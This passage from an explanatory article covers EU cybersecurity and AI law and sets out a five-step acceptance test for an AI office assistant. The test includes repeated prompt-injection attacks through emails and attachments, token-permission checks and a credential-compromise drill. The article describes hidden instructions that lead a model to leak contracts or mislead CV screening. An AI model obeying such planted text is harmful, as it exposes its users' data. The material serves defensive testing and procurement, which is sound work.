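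The cost of a safe default depends on how many customers need the risky feature. If 200 of the 2,000 customers write to many outsiders and each spends five hours widening the assistant's access, they spend 1,000 hours in total, or $100,000. This is much less than the expected losses. If all 2,000 needed the feature, they would spend $1 million and still end up exposed. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows for this by letting a maker and a business customer agree on different settings for a tailor-made product.

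Small firms have a stronger complaint about the fixed costs. If assessment and paperwork cost $50,000 per product, a vendor with 2,000 customers spends $25 per customer, while a vendor with 20 spends $2,500. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that the act has no exemptions based on size or revenue. Instead, small firms get non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced in July 2026. But changing a default setting takes a small firm no longer than a large one, so the complaint applies more to formal assessment than to safe defaults.

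Unpaid maintainers are the hardest case. The volunteers behind the PDF library earn nothing from the thirty products that contain it, and vulnerability reports are getting cheaper to produce. According to the Center for Internet Security, automated systems in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge final found 18 real flaws at an average cost of about $152 per completed task, but only 11 of those flaws received patches. cURL still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

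The Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts these volunteers. It doesn't cover free software that its makers don't monetise, and it sets lighter rules for foundations that support such software for commercial use, which it calls "open-source software stewards". A company that builds the library into a product must exercise "due diligence" over it, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers, repair its own product and share the code for any fix it writes. This puts the work on the companies that earn money from the software, but if all thirty makers find the same flaw, the volunteers could receive thirty reports and several competing fixes, each of which a person has to check. Nobody sells the official MCP kits either, so in that dispute the duty would probably fall first on the makers of the products that contain them.

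Liability can also make a vendor pay for its choices. A separate EU directive from 2024 lets individuals claim compensation for injury, property damage or loss of private data caused by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company whose assistant leaks its contracts will usually have to rely on its agreement with the vendor, so it should read the clause that caps damages as carefully as the security promises.

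### What binds whom in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices, and its AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Makers of covered products sold in the EU, including products already in use | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
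| Cyber Resilience Act: secure default settings, updates and other product requirements | The same makers, for new or substantially modified products | Binding from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: cybersecurity of the most capable general-purpose models | The developers of those models | Binding since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Companies that put those systems on the market | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |
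| UK code of practice and ETSI standard for AI security | Anyone who adopts them or accepts them in a contract | Voluntary |
| CISA's guidance and pledge | Companies that choose to follow or sign them | Voluntary |

None of these rules yet requires the vendor to deliver the narrow assistant, but the vendor may already have to report attacks that exploit a flaw in it. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

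A product's date of sale can decide whether a rule ever applies to it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, and systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer that buys a recruitment system in November 2027 may therefore never get these protections by law, but it can ask for them in the contract.

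### The legal wording on default settings

From December 2027, the European Union will require products to be "made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. Automatic security updates must be "enabled as a default setting" where applicable, with an easy way to opt out. The product must also record security-relevant activity unless the user declines. Makers must generally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

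The act doesn't list which settings are secure. Its requirements apply "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. A maker that considers a requirement irrelevant must justify this in its technical documentation, which the authorities can demand but customers may never see. The assistant's vendor could argue that writing to anyone is the product's purpose. But the act also requires a product to limit its attack surface and process only the data its purpose needs, which weakens that argument. The authorities will have to decide by how much.

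Whether the act covers the assistant also depends on how people access it. Mondaq points out that software users reach only through a browser is not itself a covered product. If employees install the assistant, the act covers the installed program and any of the vendor's servers that it needs to work. If they open it in a browser tab, the act may not cover it, although the code and the danger are the same.

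### Rules that stop short of the model

The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a model that the vendor rents from another company, because the act excludes cloud services "designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer". The vendor still has to secure what its own product does with the model's answers.

Prompt injection also makes it hard to apply the act's requirement that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", because text in an email is known to sometimes control a model. Read literally, the requirement could forbid any product whose model reads strangers' mail. It is more workable to apply it to the product as a whole. If a hidden instruction controls the model but the gateway blocks the resulting payment, the attacker has not achieved anything the product was meant to prevent. In the broad assistant, the same instruction could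 send out every contract in the company, and the vendor would find it much harder to claim compliance.

The AI Act comes closer to regulating behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article also asks for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Such inputs seem to include the sentence a candidate hides in a CV. The article covers ordinary errors and faults in a separate paragraph. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker, for instance because real inputs differ from the test data.

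Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity but sets no maximum attack success rate. It also directs the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Makers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state how often attacks succeed. An employer could therefore learn how well a recruitment system ranks honest candidates without learning how easily a dishonest candidate can deceive it.

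The two laws also overlap. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires. The July amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), copied this rule into the AI Act. The Council of the EU (2026) says this was meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws fit together. Without the condition about the declaration, a maker could comply through safe settings and prompt updates and never test the model against an attacker. But the maker issues the declaration itself, so the condition's strength depends on how well the declaration is checked.

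Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own duty to protect those models and the machines they run on, for example against theft. According to Digital Policy Alert, this duty has been in force since August 2025. It does not cover the settings of other companies' products. A clause in the amended AI Act is more useful to a buyer. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The buyer of an ordinary office assistant can ask whether its vendor has such an agreement.

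### Codes, guidance and the CISA pledge

The UK code and the ETSI standard deal with AI more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act, but they bind a company only if a law or a contract refers to them. A buyer who wants these protections should therefore name the document and its version in the contract. The Cyber Resilience Act allows any organisation to demand more than the legal minimum for its own purchases, and obliges EU governments to consider its security requirements when they buy.

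US guidance for manufacturers is demanding but voluntary. Under January 2025 guidance on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), manufacturers "should" write new product lines in memory-safe languages and publish a plan for their old code by the end of that year. The advice on agents that CISA (2026) and its partners released in May is also voluntary.

CISA's secure-by-design pledge began in May 2024 with seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login. CISA gave signers a year to show progress and the "discretion to decide how best they can meet and demonstrate the core criteria". A signer could start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the vendor Bright Defense, counts 367 signers in 2026.

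There is little public evidence that the pledge changed products. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project at CISA, told The Record that it was having "significant impacts" and had exceeded expectations, but he was judging his own project halfway through its first year. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to signers' own accounts, with a disclaimer that CISA endorses none of the companies or products. Some of the changes they describe may be real and important, but the companies may have planned to make them anyway. The original one-year period has ended, so a signature from 2024 is weak evidence about a product on sale now. Bright Defense sensibly advises buyers to ask signers what changed after they joined, and to ask other vendors for evidence on the same goals.

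Certification may eventually give buyers firmer evidence. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed voluntary certificates that companies could use to demonstrate compliance with EU law, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026). Until such certificates are available, buyers have to do much of the checking themselves.

### An acceptance test in five steps

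Suppose a company wants to test the office assistant before buying it. It sets up a separate environment with invented employees, mailboxes and contracts, and writes down in advance which results would lead it to reject the product. It puts a unique phrase in each test document so that staff can recognise the text if it appears where it shouldn't.

1. *Install it and change nothing.* A tester follows the vendor's quick-start instructions and accepts every suggested answer. From a second machine, the tester records which ports respond and whether each asks for a login. The tester also records which outside addresses the assistant contacts on its first day, whether it keeps logs, whether it updates itself and what it remembers. After the first update, the tester repeats the check, since an update can change a setting.
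2. *List every permission.* For each one, the tester names the task that needs it and tries to go beyond it.
3. *Attack it repeatedly.* The attacks arrive through every route that outsiders can use, such as emails, attachments and calendar invitations.
4. *Compromise one part in a drill.* The tester receives the assistant's credentials and finds out how far they reach, while the company's staff try to notice and stop the intrusion.
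5. *Test the vendor's response.* The company picks a published flaw in a component of the assistant and times how long the vendor takes to explain whether it affects the product.

The second step could produce a list like this:

| Permission | Task that needs it | Test with the assistant's token | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's own mail | Drafting replies | Open the user's latest message | Accept |
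| Read every mailbox | None | Open a colleague's test mailbox | Refuse until the vendor narrows the token |
| Send mail to any address | Writing to clients | Send a message to an address nobody has approved | Accept only if the mail service enforces approval |
| Change any calendar | Moving the user's meetings | Move another team's meeting | Limit to the user's own meetings |

The tester should use the assistant's token directly instead of asking the assistant in the chat. The assistant may refuse to open a colleague's mailbox even though its token would allow it, which would hide the excessive permission.

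A successful attack should be defined by something staff can observe, such as a test contract reaching an outside address. The tester separately counts how often the model tried to send the contract, because a control may have stopped the attempt. Testers should also have several days to improve their attacks after each failure, since defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapt. They then choose their best attacks and run them unchanged to measure the success rate. The test should mix ordinary jobs in with the attacks, because an assistant that refused every request would otherwise pass.

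The drill tests the claim that the rest of the company is safe if the model is not. Its record might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The tester starts using the assistant's token |
| 09:50 | The tester has opened one mailbox, one calendar and, unexpectedly, a shared folder of invoices |
| 10:30 | An alert reaches the security staff |
| 10:45 | Staff revoke the token, and the mail service refuses it at once |
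| 11:45 | The invoice folder finally refuses it too, because that service had stored an earlier approval for an hour |
| 15:00 | The assistant is working again with new credentials and a clean memory |

Detection took 90 minutes and recovery took six hours. The tester could read invoices for 165 minutes, but the company would have recorded an intrusion of only 105 minutes if it had stopped measuring when staff revoked the token.

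The Center for Internet Security suggests questions that suit the fifth step: whether the affected component is present, whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable function, whether the interface is exposed, whether the other conditions for an attack hold, and whether some control already blocks it. The center allows at most one business day for an answer. A vendor that needs two weeks in a rehearsal will probably not be faster during an attack.

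### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose the testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300, as long as the trials were independent. With a rate of 1%, that gives

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

so a system that fails once in a hundred attacks would still pass the test about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability equals exactly 5%. For *n* trials without a success, it is

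1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A limit of 1% may not be low enough. If the company receives ten malicious emails a day, or 3,650 a year, a rate of 1% would mean about 36 successful attacks a year. The test result is also consistent with no successful attacks. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

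A tester with time for 300 runs learns more from 300 different emails than from repeating a few. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 different emails, each run ten times. If chance alone decides each run, all 300 trials are independent. If the wording of the email decides everything, the ten runs of each email give the same result, so there are really only 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%. Usually both matter, so a report should give the number of different emails as well as the total number of runs.

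The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, because nobody can draw a random sample from the emails that attackers will write next year. The company has to repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the system prompt changes.

If one attack in 300 trials succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate rises only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The vendor may add a filter for the email used in that attack and ask the company to repeat just that trial. A pass would show only that the filter recognises that email, so the company should write new attacks and run the full test again.

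Testing a fixed limit takes far fewer trials. If the refund agent's gateway allows at most $100 per customer, the tester can request $100, then $101, then two simultaneous payments of $60. The gateway's rule doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is, so the tester learns more from a few well-chosen cases and a code review than from thousands of attempts to talk the model into a large refund.

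### Signs of a merely formal pass

A product can have complete paperwork even though nobody has tested what the buyer will receive. These are some of the signs:

| What the vendor shows | Why it may mean little | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A security test of the hardened product | The buyer receives different settings | The same test on an untouched installation |
| A declaration or certificate for the application | It may cover an older version, or leave out the model | The exact versions and parts it covers |
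| A list of software components | The Cyber Resilience Act requires only the top-level ones, and may leave the list private | The components inside those components, and the model's version |
| An attack success rate of zero | It may come from a few fixed attacks that the developers had already seen | The number of different attacks, and whether testers could adapt them |
| Human approval of risky actions | Users may approve without reading | How many planted dangerous requests users refused |
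| A successful incident exercise | It may have been a discussion in a meeting room | The time at which each service refused the revoked credential |

A buyer should also be suspicious of a test that no product has ever failed. The buyer can check the test by introducing a flaw, such as giving the assistant access to a second mailbox, and seeing whether the testers notice.

The company may decide to buy the assistant even though it failed part of the test. The Center for Internet Security's rules for postponed patches work well here too. Each exception needs a named owner, a written account of the controls that make it tolerable, an expiry date and an automatic trigger that reopens the decision, such as a public exploit. If the assistant can still read the invoice folder, for example, the company might name the head of finance as the owner, require a daily review of access to the folder and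 give the vendor 60 days to narrow the token's permissions.
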